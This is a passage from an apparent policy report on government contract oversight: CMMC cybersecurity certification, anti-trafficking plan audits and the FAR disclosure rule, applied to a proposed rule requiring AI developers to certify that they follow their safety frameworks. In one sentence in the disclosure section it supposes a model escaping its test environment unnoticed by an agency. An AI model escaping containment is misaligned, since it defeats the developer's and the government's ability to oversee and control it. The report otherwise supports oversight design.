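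Nine settlements in under four years is few for an industry with tens of thousands of companies, so most inaccurate scores probably go unpunished. In August 2026, *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reported that self-assessed scores had reached an all-time high while contractors questioned their accuracy. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two surveys published that week gave a consistent picture. The companies behind the surveys, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, sell security and compliance services, so they benefit when contractors feel unprepared. Still, a contractor has little reason to tell a surveyor that its score is unreliable unless it thinks so.

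### The attempt to bring in outside assessors

The Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program in early 2020. The program mostly kept the existing security requirements but changed who checks them. The table shows the levels and dates from Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026) and their status after the department intervened in July 2026.

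| Level | Requirements | Assessor | Planned start | Status after July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic controls | The company | November 10, 2025 | In force |
| 2, self-assessed | 110 from NIST SP 800-171 | The company | November 10, 2025 | In force |
| 2, outside assessment | The same 110 | An authorized private firm | November 10, 2026 | Suspended |
| 3 | The 110 plus 24 more | The government | November 10, 2027 | Suspended |

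A Level 2 assessment is valid for three years. The program also kept the signature requirement, so a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies. When the first phase began, the Department of War's *About CMMC* (2025) included a reminder to submit these affirmations with the assessments.

The department expected outsiders to assess nearly all the suppliers that needed Level 2. It estimated that 37% of its suppliers would need Level 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). This 37% was made up of 35% that would need an outside assessment and only 2% that could assess themselves.

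On July 13, 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the department had suspended outside assessments, four months before they were due to become a standard contract requirement. The suspension also covered all later stages of the program. The department kept the self-assessments, promised some government-led ones, and gave a task force 60 days to review the program.

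Contracting officers also had to remove the outside-assessment terms from existing contracts. They must do this before exercising the next option or at the next scheduled administrative change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Companies that had paid early for an outside assessment lost much of the advantage it gave them.

Cost was one of the two main reasons officials gave. The Small Business Administration estimated that a small firm could pay about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Holland & Knight (2026) put the number of small businesses facing compliance costs at more than 100,000.

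These figures support the suspension less well than they first appear to. If the estimates are comparable, a firm that assesses itself still bears about two-thirds of the cost, presumably because most of the money goes on security and documentation that its contracts already required. Suspending the outside assessment therefore saves about a third, and a firm that saves much more is probably skipping some of the security.

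The other reason was a shortage of assessors. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there were too few to complete the evaluations by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Two months earlier, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were around 100 assessors, while experts thought the program needed thousands.

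Contractors sent the department more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That is a modest majority, given that most respondents were companies that would have paid for the assessments. Aside from cost, Davies also objected that CMMC concentrates on a company's condition at one point in time, so a network that passes in March can be insecure by June. Self-assessment has the same weakness, and it also lacks an outside assessor who might notice problems.

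Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, disagreed with the retreat, arguing in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was no time to loosen the standard. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* pointed out that without outside assessments, the government depends on self-reported scores, so a false score may expose a contractor to more False Claims Act liability than before.

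In practice, requiring a certification shifts much of the checking from assessors beforehand to whistleblowers and prosecutors afterwards. Under that arrangement, MORSECORP's false score went uncorrected for more than two years.

The program's future was still undecided in late 2026. Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (2026) judged that the department had "essentially ended" it. August Schell's *CMMC Phase II Suspended*, a technology vendor's account, noted that the memo paused the underlying regulations but did not repeal them, and that repeal would take further rulemaking. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that in late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address long-standing problems.

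The cost argument that halted CMMC's second phase mostly would not apply to an AI rule. Perhaps a dozen or two developers sell frontier models, compared with 100,000 small manufacturers under CMMC, and the largest could easily pay $600,000 for an assessment. The shortage of assessors would be worse in one respect, because CMMC assessors work through an established list of requirements, whereas few people outside the AI companies can judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge. A drafter who wants outside assessment should count the qualified assessors before setting a date. Starting with a few models a year would also be sensible, since a rule that nobody can comply with on time gives its opponents a strong argument for suspending it.

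### Having a framework and following it

MORSECORP's false score came to light because an employee knew the true one. Safety staff at AI developers similarly know whether the company finished an evaluation before a release or skipped it to meet a deadline. If the company signs a statement that it did the work, they have a definite claim to contradict, and the False Claims Act offers them a share of the recovery for doing so. The executive who signs also has a reason to ask the staff first. These incentives are most of what a signature adds, and they depend almost entirely on what the signed statement says.

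Suppose the certification reads "we have implemented a safety framework". A developer with a two-page document and one part-time employee could sign it fairly honestly. The developer could probably also sign after releasing a model that crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds, because a company that breaks one commitment in a framework still has the framework. A plaintiff would have a slightly stronger case with the word "implemented" than with "have", but the parties could argue for years about how much of a framework a company must carry out to have implemented it.

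"We followed our framework" is a better statement to certify, but it gives developers another reason to keep their commitments vague. A company can easily break a promise to finish a named set of tests two weeks before every release, but it is nearly impossible to catch it breaking a promise to "take appropriate steps." California's law already creates some of this pressure, and triple damages would increase it. A drafter should therefore require the certification only together with minimum elements specific enough that a vendor cannot avoid liability by being vague.

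The cybersecurity score lets a company report partial compliance, such as 95 points, while the trafficking certification allows only a yes or no. Neither answer fits an honest company with three small gaps, and most will sign "yes". An AI vendor could instead state whether it kept each commitment in its framework since the last certification, with the date and an explanation for any it did not keep. The agency would learn far more from this than from a signed "yes". A vendor that disclosed a lapse would also be at less risk of a fraud claim, since it would be hard to show that it had deceived the agency.

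The agency then has to act on the answers. If a vendor reports that it released a model without the promised outside test, and officials keep using and paying for the model without comment, they weaken any later case about that commitment. An official who accepts the lapse should do so in writing, with reasons and a deadline for fixing it.

The agency could receive a complete and truthful certification and still not know whether the framework was any good. MORSECORP's eventual score of 110 was meaningful because NIST had chosen the 110 requirements, whereas AI developers set their own thresholds.

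## Checking the plans: what auditors found

Between 2022 and 2024, three teams of federal auditors asked to see contractors' anti-trafficking plans. They obtained 36 and judged only two complete. They also found that agencies seldom asked for the plans and often lacked the certifications that contractors should have sent them.

GAO had already reported in 2014 that acquisition officials at the Defense Department, the State Department and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid, did not always know their anti-trafficking duties or carry them out. In 2021 it reported similar findings about the Defense Department. Agencies responded with required training and better guidance. By 2024 most of the contracting officials GAO interviewed knew how to report an allegation of trafficking, but few had checked whether the contractor had an adequate plan.

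### Three audits and their samples

*Audit of Department of State Actions To Prevent Unlawful Trafficking in Persons* (2022), by the State Department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), covered overseas contracts for security, construction, and facility and household services. Each was worth more than $550,000, then the threshold for a plan. The auditors checked a random sample of 80 of the 329 such contracts for the anti-trafficking clause. They then picked 16 of the 80 for closer study based on signs of higher risk, such as migrant labor or housing provided by the contractor. The result for the 80 is a fair estimate for all 329, but the findings about the 16 apply only to those contracts.

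USAID OIG's *Counter-Trafficking in Persons* (2023) examined 27 of the 99 awards managed by three of the agency's nine missions in Asia. Auditors chose 24 at random from those that met a minimum value. Because they were finding so many defects, they added three awards that supported Tibetan communities in China. Only 12 of the 27 were contracts, and the other 15 were assistance awards, such as grants, which carried nearly the same plan requirement.

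For its 2024 report, GAO selected 12 contracts, three each from the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State and from USAID. The agencies had awarded them in fiscal 2022 or 2023, for amounts between $637,000 and $590 million. GAO's auditors looked for overseas work in countries or industries with a known trafficking risk, and generally preferred larger contracts. They did not present the results as typical of federal contracting.

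All three teams relied on files and interviews. The pandemic kept the State and USAID auditors from visiting work sites. None of the audits measured how contractors treated their workers.

### From the clause to the certification

The clause creates a contractor's duty to have a plan, and agencies usually included it. The State Department's auditors found it in all 80 contracts in their random sample. At USAID, however, seven of 27 cases lacked the correct clause in the award, the notice inviting applications, or both.

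The table shows how many of the 12 contracts in GAO's sample met each step.

| Step | Homeland Security | Defense | State | USAID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in the solicitation and contract | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 12 of 12 |
| Certification provision in the solicitation | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 7 of 12 |
| Required certifications obtained on time | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 12 |
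| Plan requested (optional) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 12 |

Five solicitations lacked the certification provision, which notifies bidders that the winner must certify its plan before award. For eight contracts, officials either did not obtain every certification that was due or obtained the first one only after award. Nine of the 12 contracts missed at least one of the three required steps.

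USAID OIG found a similar gap. Eighteen of the 27 awards it reviewed lacked at least one required certification, and none of the files documented a way to track the certifications. Of the 12 awards that were contracts, six lacked certifications from subcontractors and five lacked subcontractors' plans.

USAID officials told GAO that their contract-writing software puts the clause in every contract but includes the certification provision only when the contract's value and place of work require it. They said including the provision takes an additional step, which may explain why it was sometimes missing. They attributed the missing certifications to human error. Defense and State officials offered no explanation.

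This pattern is a reason to put the certification duty in a single AI clause that software inserts into every purchase of a covered model. If officials have to remember to add a second provision, some solicitations will go out without it.

Agencies also disagreed about what counts as a certification. Companies that want federal contracts generally register on SAM.gov, the System for Award Management, and complete a standard set of statements there every year. Defense officials thought these statements satisfied both the pre-award and annual trafficking certifications. State Department officials accepted them only for the pre-award certification, and Homeland Security officials accepted them for neither. USAID officials rejected them for the annual certification and deferred to OMB, the White House budget office, on the pre-award one.

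An OMB official told GAO that a SAM.gov entry was not enough, because each certification has to concern a particular contract. But when the auditors raised the agencies' disagreement with OMB, OMB officials only repeated the regulation's wording.

A contractor can make a general entry on SAM.gov without having a plan. All 16 contractors in State's audit had stated there that they had read and understood the clause, including its plan requirement. One then told State Department OIG that it had no plan because the contract did not list one as a deliverable, an item the contractor must hand over. A general statement is also weak evidence in a fraud case, since the company can argue that it was not thinking of any particular contract when it made the statement.

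### What the plans contained

A second contractor in State's audit could not find its plan, and a third plan never reached the auditors. At USAID, 10 of the 27 awards had no plan. For six of the 12 contracts GAO reviewed, officials had not requested a plan and did not produce one when the auditors asked. Those six contractors may have had plans that the agency never saw.

Four of the six plans that GAO's auditors did receive fell short of the requirements. One came from a USAID contractor that had covered trafficking in its gender plan, a document about promoting gender equality in the project. The trafficking section contained none of the required elements. It instead contained the contractor's certification that it had a plan, which was the only evidence of one.

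The other three omitted one or more elements, such as the recruitment and wage plan or the procedures for preventing trafficking by subcontractors. The contracting officer had read one of these, a subcontractor's plan, and judged it complete. This is only one case, but it suggests that requiring officials to read plans would not be enough, since this official had a short list of elements to check and still missed an omission. An AI framework would be much harder to review, which is a reason to give the job to a specialist office.

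State's auditors reported how many of their 13 plans contained each element:

- procedures for agents and subcontractors: nine
- an awareness program: eight
- a process for reporting violations: eight
- a recruitment and wage plan: seven
- a housing plan: one of the two that needed it

The State Department OIG failed all 13 plans, including five that contained every element on this list that applied to them, because none suited the size and nature of its contract or gave the number of non-US citizens the contractor would employ. Most were general company policies, and only five cited the contract number.

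That test was strict, because the clause mentions the number of foreign workers as a factor in deciding what plan is appropriate, so a contractor could reasonably think that it did not have to state the number in its plan. GAO's auditors were more lenient. One of the two plans they passed belonged to the contractor's parent company and contained nothing about the contract. The auditors noted that OMB's advice allows a company-wide plan if it suits the work.

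USAID's auditors found that none of the 17 plans they reviewed included all the required elements. They described 13 as broad corporate documents that did not address trafficking in the context of the award.

| Audit | Awards examined | No plan obtained | Plans read | Judged complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department OIG, 2022 | 16 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| USAID OIG, 2023 | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| GAO, 2024 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
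| **Total** | **55** | **19** | **36** | **2** |

The samples do not overlap, so no award is counted twice. Two complete plans out of 36 is just under 6%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the rate for federal contractors. Two of the three teams deliberately looked for risky work. The third took most of its awards from a few missions in Asia and added three more because of the problems it was finding. Some of the USAID plans came from grant recipients rather than contractors.

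The teams also applied different tests. If State's auditors had accepted company-wide plans, as GAO's did, the five fuller plans would probably have passed, raising the total to seven of 36, or 19%. The USAID figure might have risen too, because the auditors did not separate plans that lacked an element from plans that were merely too general.

Some findings do not depend on which test is used. At least 11 of the 36 plans lacked whole elements, eight in State's audit and three in GAO's, before counting the USAID plans or the gender plan. The auditors could not obtain a plan for about a third of the awards. An AI clause that accepts one framework for all of a vendor's customers should state this explicitly, or auditors will disagree about whether the same document complies.

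### Why officials did not check

Officials don't have to request the plan, and few did. None of the 27 USAID files documented a review of a plan. State Department procurement officials told the department's OIG that contracting staff should review plans as part of their ordinary duties, but neither the FAR nor the department's own guidance included that instruction.

Many officials also assumed that their contracts were low-risk. At least one official on each of the 12 contracts GAO reviewed said so, although GAO had selected the contracts partly because the country or type of work was risky. Officials pointed out that the employees were American or local citizens, had passed background checks, or worked on a guarded compound. Yet military investigators had confirmed that a contractor providing food services on bases in Kuwait from 2015 to 2017 had underpaid its workers, withheld their passports,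 charged them excessive recruitment fees and housed them in substandard conditions.

State's auditors heard similar reasons from contracting officer's representatives, the technical staff who oversee the work day to day. On eight of the 16 contracts, the representative was not concerned about trafficking because the workers were local or because of the type of service. One representative in Chad thought recruitment and housing plans were irrelevant because the contract was not for construction.

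Another official, who oversaw a security contract in Pakistan, thought such plans were unnecessary because all the workers were Pakistani. The contractor was housing more than 30 employees from other parts of the country and deducting the rent from their wages. The official should have inspected this housing, but he thought there was none because the contract did not list housing as an item. The auditors did not report that the housing was unsafe.

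The State Department OIG blamed the department's guidance for part of this. The department's bulletins and courses applied to every contract but focused on migrant workers, so staff could conclude that other contracts needed no monitoring. Representatives on 15 of the 16 contracts had not written the monitoring strategy that the department required, and those on 12 had not done the required monitoring. Contracting officers were supposed to verify this work, but on 14 contracts they did not know whether anyone was monitoring for trafficking.

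Agencies had done little to tell staff which purchases were risky. In 2019 OMB asked them to analyze their spending, and later supplied a template with more than 50 risky categories of products and services. GAO found that Homeland Security, Defense and State had started this analysis, but none had ranked its risks. A group of postgraduate students did the Defense Department's analysis, which covered only a few categories and had not led to an update. USAID had not done the analysis and questioned whether it would be useful. Contracting officials at all four agencies said they did not know whether their agency had identified any risky categories.

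An official buying an AI writing assistant could just as easily judge the purchase low-risk, so under a rule requiring safety frameworks, whether anyone reads the framework should not depend on the buyer's view of the risk.

Lack of knowledge and time contributed too. USAID OIG interviewed 38 USAID officials, and 26 knew little or nothing about the anti-trafficking requirements. Homeland Security officials suggested workload as a possible cause of missing paperwork. At the Defense Department, one person handled anti-trafficking contract policy along with other subjects.

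Training had improved by 2024, but partly because of the audit. Of the 27 contracting officials whose records GAO sought, 22 had taken the relevant course. Ten of the 22 either took it after the auditors first contacted them or said that the auditors' questions had prompted them.

Officials on six of the 12 contracts told GAO's auditors that requesting a plan before award could discourage bidders or slow the process. But officials at all four agencies also thought an early request would make sure the contractor understood its duties and let the agency later hold it to what it had written. Discouraging bidders is less of a concern for frontier AI, because the large developers can easily send a copy of an existing framework.

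On seven of the 12 contracts, officials reported monitoring steps such as interviewing workers or observing work sites, and they generally recognized that construction was risky. But on three of the seven construction contracts, poor security or limits on movement made visits difficult. The FAR Council had suggested that a written plan could be useful in such situations. An agency buying access to an AI model is usually in a similar position because it cannot observe how the developer tests and secures the model.

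### The repairs so far

After its inspector general's audit, the State Department stopped letting contracting officers decide whether bidders had to submit their plans with their proposals. Since May 2023, it has required bidders to do so whenever the plan requirement applies. Contracting staff must then evaluate the plans against a checklist.

One contract in GAO's sample fell under the new rule, but the contracting officer did not follow it. The solicitation instead made the plan due 30 days after award. Officials did not request the plan then because the project was running late, and they received it about seven months after award.

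One contract signed soon after a rule changed is weak evidence that the rule has failed. The department's later experience is more discouraging. According to GAO's updates on its recommendations, the department began reviewing its contract files in March 2024, and by June 2026 it had completed a first review and found continuing gaps.

The 2024 audit produced nine recommendations. By August 2026 the agencies had fully carried out one and partly addressed three, leaving five open.

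| Agency | Recommendation | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Manage trafficking risks systematically | Partly addressed; risk checklist introduced in June 2025 |
| Homeland Security | Review a subset of contracts | Implemented |
| Defense | Manage trafficking risks systematically | Open; considering a pilot on construction contracts |
| Defense | Review a subset of contracts | Open; planning a review |
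| State | Set a time to reassess its measures | Partly addressed; a team to start work in late 2026 |
| State | Check for annual certifications | Partly addressed; first review found gaps |
| USAID | Manage trafficking risks systematically | Open; no further information by December 2025 |
| USAID | Review a subset of contracts | Open; no further information by December 2025 |
| OMB | Clarify whether SAM.gov entries suffice | Open; deciding on next steps in September 2025 |

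Problems remained even where GAO closed its recommendation. Homeland Security carried out the review GAO had asked for, checking contracts at three of its components in fiscal 2025. Most met the requirements, but some still lacked the clause or records of the certification. The department's new checklist is meant to send risky contracts to a labor adviser, but as of August 2026 officials said there had been no such contracts. That may be accurate, since most of the department's work is domestic, but one would also expect that answer from officials who assume the risk is low.

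USAID had been promising fixes for longer. Between fiscal 2010 and 2015, several audits recommended better controls over contractors' compliance with anti-trafficking rules. The agency agreed each time and reported corrective action, yet its inspector general found defects in every award examined for the 2023 report. The inspector general lists only one of that report's five recommendations as still open, a recommendation about the design of aid programs. The State Department took over USAID's remaining programs in July 2025, so the two recommendations that GAO addressed to USAID may never lead to any change.

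State's rule is still a better model for AI than the FAR's optional request, but it needs a way to stop officials from skipping it. The contract software could block the award, or the first payment, until someone records that the framework has arrived. The FAR councils worried in 2007 that such a condition would delay awards, but that concern applies much less when the vendor has already published the framework.

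### Whether incomplete plans mean more trafficking

A contractor could object that these findings only concern paperwork. A company can pay its workers properly and let them keep their passports without writing a plan, or write an excellent plan and ignore it. Officials reported no trafficking allegations on any of the 12 contracts in GAO's sample, although for most of them the plan was incomplete or the auditors could not obtain one.

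Reviews conducted before plans were required give the objection some support. In 2011 the State Department's Office of Inspector General looked at 10 contracts at US posts in Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria and found that nine contractors' practices did not increase the risk of trafficking. The tenth had employees working double shifts without overtime pay and charged them about a month's pay to renew their work permits. That year the office also found that contractors at posts in four Gulf states engaged in practices associated with trafficking. None of these companies had to have a compliance plan, so much of the difference between them must have another explanation, perhaps local labor practices.

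In three fiscal years, USAID OIG received only six hotline complaints about possible trafficking violations in Asia, and agency officials thought the true number was probably much higher. Of 135 representatives of contractors, grant recipients and their subcontractors, 92 did not know that the prime recipient must report allegations to the inspector general, and 22 of the 25 USAID staff who oversaw awards from day to day did not know either. A worker could complain to any of them without the complaint reaching an investigator.

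Incomplete plans can also reduce the number of complaints. Five of State's 13 plans had no process for reporting violations, and five had no awareness program to tell workers what the rules were. A lack of complaints under such a plan is therefore poor evidence that the plan is harmless.

But under-reporting does not establish that the number of unreported cases is large, or that a complete plan would reduce it. None of the three audits compared the treatment of workers under complete and incomplete plans, so they cannot show whether complete plans lead to better treatment.

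The debarment record has the same weakness. A law of October 2022 requires agency heads to send suspension and debarment officials any inspector general's report that substantiates a trafficking allegation. GAO found that these officials received no such referrals at any of the four agencies in fiscal 2022 and 2023. This means only that no allegation passed through an investigation, a substantiated report and a referral in those two years. Some allegations took other routes:

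- The Army debarred an employee of a contractor for buying sex, after the company reported him and fired him.
- The Navy continued to monitor its suspension of a contractor's employee whom prosecutors had charged with trafficking a minor. The contractor had learned of the case from news reports.
- In September 2023 a prime contractor disclosed that its subcontractor had withheld workers' passports and failed to process their work permits. The Army was considering what to do.

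The first two actions were against individuals. The government's database of contractor misconduct did not label either as a trafficking case, so a contracting officer who searched it for trafficking cases before making an award would not have found them.

The Army Corps of Engineers looked for abuses more directly, by surveying workers. The surveys and contractors' own reports produced allegations on two contracts that subcontractors had withheld pay, kept a passport and refused to pay for a worker's journey home. The inspector general and the Army's criminal investigators declined to investigate because the prime contractors were already dealing with the problems. When GAO reported, one contractor had taken corrective action and the other was still doing so. The Corps kept receiving new survey responses about one of them.

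If agencies ran such surveys on many contracts, they could compare the answers with the quality of each contractor's plan and begin to learn whether the plans work. An agency buying AI could also interview a vendor's safety staff in confidence and ask whether the company ran the tests it promised in its framework. The agency could then learn of a broken commitment that the vendor had left out of its certification.

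## Requiring disclosure and setting penalties

Companies usually learn of problems before an agency does. A disclosure duty requires them to report those problems, rather than leaving the agency to find them through worker surveys or staff interviews. The ethics clause has included such a duty since December 2008, and a contractor that fails to disclose risks exclusion from federal contracts. Defense contractors have reported far more under this duty than they did voluntarily. But the duty covers only fraud and related offenses, so an AI rule that copied it would miss most safety incidents.

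### From suspicion to report

If the compliance director of a defense contractor hears that a team has been charging the Navy for hours spent on private work, the company must first decide whether it has "credible evidence" of a violation. The 2007 draft said "reasonable grounds to believe", and many respondents feared that companies would report every rumor to be safe. The councils changed the wording on the advice of the Justice Department's criminal division, which had discussed it with industry. They explained in the Federal Register that credible evidence is a higher standard and allows time for a preliminary examination. The director can compare timesheets and question the team before reporting, without having to finish a full investigation.

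The duty to disclose covers only federal crimes involving fraud, conflicts of interest, bribery or illegal gratuities, and violations of the civil False Claims Act. The violation must also be connected to the award, performance or closeout of a government contract. The draft's wording was broader, and one respondent asked whether a contractor would have to report an employee's traffic offense on federal land, which the final wording does not require.

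If the evidence is credible, the company writes to the agency's inspector general and sends a copy to the contracting officer. When many agencies order from one shared contract, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires notice to two inspectors general, one at the agency that placed the order and one at the agency responsible for the contract. Defense contractors send their disclosures to a single office, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG), according to its *Contractor Disclosure Program*. An AI rule should also name one recipient, since a developer may sell the same model to dozens of agencies.

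The company must disclose in a "timely" way. Respondents proposed limits of 30, 60 or 90 days, but the councils thought any fixed period would be arbitrary, partly because it was hard to say when it should begin. They measured timeliness from when the contractor decides the evidence is credible, or from the contract award if that comes later, so a company that examines its evidence slowly can take longer to disclose.

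The control system's disclosure duty lasts for at least three years after the final payment on a contract. The councils had considered ending it when the contract closed, but the Justice Department told them that fraud often occurs during closeout.

According to its 2025 brochure, the DoD inspector general's office confirms receipt of a disclosure in writing and may investigate. It coordinates any remedies with the Justice Department and the military, and writes to the contractor again when it finishes its evaluation. The contractor gets no promise of leniency in advance. If the contractor marks the information confidential, the government must protect it as far as the law allows.

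### When silence becomes a ground for debarment

Three overlapping rules require disclosure, and the broadest applies even to contractors that never signed the ethics clause.

| Rule | Contractors covered | Contracts covered | What they must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics clause, basic duty | All with the clause | The contract containing the clause | Listed crimes and False Claims Act violations |
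| Ethics clause, control system | Those outside the small-business and commercial exemptions | All their government contracts | The same |
| Suspension and debarment rules | All government contractors | All their government contracts | The same, plus significant overpayments |

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.1003 Requirements*, an official may suspend or debar a contractor if one of its principals knowingly fails to make a timely disclosure of fraud or another listed matter. This applies even to an AI vendor whose $1 license is too small to require the ethics clause.

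The councils limited the ground to principals because respondents feared that a company could lose its contracts over something known only to a junior employee. But they wanted agencies to read "principal" broadly enough to include compliance officers and heads of internal audit. They also refused to add a "should have known" standard. In the Navy example, the compliance director's knowledge would probably count against the company, but a clerk's would not.

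That limit would create a problem for AI because the engineer who sees a model misbehave may be several levels below anyone who counts as a principal, and managers would have a reason not to ask about incidents. A framework clause could require staff to send incident reports to a named executive within a day, so that the company could not avoid the duty by keeping its leaders uninformed.

Contractors also had to disclose known violations from before the rule took effect if the contract was still open or had ended within three years. Some called this unfair, but the councils replied that fraud had always been illegal and only the duty to report it was new. That reply would not work for most AI incidents, because the underlying event may have broken no law. An AI rule could instead require each vendor to submit a one-time list of serious past incidents involving the models it is selling.

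### Self-incrimination, privilege and vagueness

Many respondents feared that reporting violations and giving investigators "full cooperation" would force companies to disclose confidential legal advice and employees to incriminate themselves. The councils doubted that any contract clause could do this, but they added explicit protections to the clause. A contractor does not have to waive attorney-client privilege or hand over its lawyers' working papers, and individuals keep their Fifth Amendment rights. The contractor may also continue its own investigation and defend itself in any dispute.

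The protections are limited because the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination does not extend to corporations and privilege does not cover facts. A contractor can withhold its lawyer's memo about the false timesheets, but not the fact that the team falsified them. An AI vendor may have its lawyers run the review after a serious incident, so a clause should require the vendor to supply the system logs and a factual account, no matter who led the review.

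The councils partly addressed the complaint about vagueness by raising the standard of evidence, listing the types of crime and defining full cooperation, but they did not define "timely".

Another worry was that employees would stop reporting problems internally if they knew everything would go to the government. The councils thought the rule would instead strengthen people inside the company who were arguing for disclosure. Their main evidence came from the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites and already had a disclosure clause in its contracts. Its inspector general reported that disclosures had increased and were coming earlier. One respondent countered that the office had used the clause to investigate employees who left work early. The favorable account is useful but hardly independent, since it came from the office that ran the program.

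One respondent argued that a company that reports a crime will probably be punished, while one that says nothing may escape punishment. Punishing silence, in this view, would increase the penalty only if the government found out some other way. The councils answered that disclosure, though now compulsory, would still count in a contractor's favor in debarment and sentencing. But they acknowledged that the question of timely disclosure would not come up unless the government discovered the violation independently.

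The respondent's argument is therefore strongest where the government is unlikely to discover a problem on its own. Auditors can find billing fraud in invoices and timesheets, but an agency is unlikely to notice that an AI developer's model escaped its test environment. A rule for AI needs whistleblower protections and access to records as well as a penalty for failing to disclose.

### What contractors have disclosed

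The mandatory duty replaced a voluntary program that the Defense Department had run since 1986. GSA's inspector general's office (GSA OIG 2012) reported that disclosures peaked at 58 in one year soon after the program began, then declined. According to GAO's *DOD Procurement* (1996), the government recovered less than $100,000 in 63% of cases, and cases took an average of 2.8 years to close.

The counts below come from GSA OIG, from GAO's *Defense Contracting Integrity* (2009), and from the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Mandatory Disclosure* (2019).

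| Period | Duty | Defense Department | GSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year, soon after 1986 | Voluntary | 58 | – |
| 2008 | Voluntary | 9 accepted | – |
| First seven months from December 2008 | Mandatory | 41 | – |
| October 2016 to March 2017 | Mandatory | 274 | 7 |
| October 2017 to March 2018 | Mandatory | 113 | 5 |

The 41 disclosures in the first seven months equal about 70 a year, nearly eight times the number in 2008. Such a sudden rise is hard to explain by anything other than the new duty, though some contractors may previously have told contracting officers about problems informally. The later fall from 274 to 113 is harder to interpret. Contractors may have committed fewer violations or become less willing to report them, or the earlier figure may have been unusually high.

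In the 2017–18 period, 68% of the defense disclosures concerned labor mischarging, which usually means billing the government for hours that nobody worked or that belonged to another job. About 36 disclosures in six months concerned anything else, in an industry with tens of thousands of companies. In Covington's *Missing Data Hinders Contractor Disclosure Rule Nine Years In* (2017), Fred Levy, a lawyer who advises contractors, said he had heard some officials complain of getting "mostly the small stuff". He also said his clients knew the rule well and preferred to disclose when in doubt. Both could be true, because a company can much more easily report timesheet fraud by one employee than a bribe paid by its chief executive.

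Defense contractors returned $200 million after self-reporting, according to BloombergQuint's *Defense Contractors Return $200 Million in Self-Reporting Waste*, which drew on a tally by the inspector general's hotline staff. The total does not show how much of the money the government would have recovered anyway. In one case, Sierra Nevada Corporation told the Pentagon in December 2012 that it might have received overpayments for development costs.

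The watchdog group POGO (2011) complained that the government had published almost nothing substantive about how the disclosure duty was working. It wanted every inspector general to report the number and types of disclosures, the government's response, and any suspensions or debarments for failing to disclose. An AI clause should require the office that receives incident reports to publish a similar summary each year. The summary could give totals without naming vendors, and other developers could learn from the common failures.

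### Who checks the ethics programs

Before the 2008 rule was final, Congress asked GAO to examine the ethics programs of the largest defense contractors. GAO surveyed all 57 companies that received more than $500 million each in defense contracts in fiscal 2006. Together they accounted for 56% of the Defense Department's contract spending.

Nearly all the companies already had most of what the new rule required. Fifty-five said they had a written code and an internal channel for reporting misconduct, and 52 had internal auditors who reviewed the ethics program. But only 15 reported to the full board every quarter, and only four required ethics training for subcontractors' employees.

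Thirty-four of the 57 companies had a policy of voluntarily disclosing violations to the government, and another 10 said they disclosed violations or encouraged disclosure without such a policy. Yet the Defense Department accepted only nine voluntary disclosures from all its contractors in 2008. Some companies may have had nothing to report, but the contrast suggests that a written promise to disclose violations, which an AI developer could easily put in its framework, has little effect unless disclosure is required.

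It is still unproven whether the required systems have reduced fraud. In the survey, companies described their own practices, and GAO visited four of them but did not test whether their programs worked or complied with the new rule. The disclosure counts do not settle the question either, because a good control system both prevents fraud and uncovers more of it.

GAO also found that nobody in the Defense Department was clearly responsible for checking that contractors had these programs. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which reviews large contractors' internal controls every three or four years, had added the new ethics requirements to its audit guidance. But the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees many contracts after award, had no plans for routine checks. One of its senior officials thought the auditors were responsible, while the auditors, the inspector general's office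 and the Pentagon's procurement policy office thought the management agency was.

According to GAO, the FAR Council added the task to the FAR's list of contract administration duties in May 2011. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented, although the rule change was not evidence that officials had begun checking.

Defense contractors must also tell their employees in writing about whistleblower protections. A later audit, DoD OIG (2023), reviewed 74 contracts and found that contracting officers had verified this for only three. They had not checked the other 71 because department guidance did not require it. An AI rule should therefore name the office that checks frameworks. It should also require that office to record each check, because the trafficking audits showed that officials sometimes skip even explicit duties.

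GAO's review also found that, as a side effect of the internal hotline requirement, contractors with their own hotline no longer had to display posters for the Defense Department's fraud hotline. At the time, employees who reported only to the company lacked the whistleblower protection that came with telling the government. The department began requiring its own posters at all contractors' work sites in 2011. A framework clause should likewise require AI vendors to tell staff how to reach the government directly, even if the company has a good internal channel.

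### Penalties under the trafficking clause

The trafficking clause gives the contracting officer a range of responses. They run roughly from mild to severe, and the government can use other legal remedies as well:

1. requiring the contractor to remove an employee from the work
2. requiring it to end a subcontract
3. suspending payments until it has taken appropriate remedial action
4. withholding the award fee, a bonus for good performance, for the period of the violation
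5. declining to extend the contract through an option
6. terminating the contract for default or cause
7. suspension or debarment

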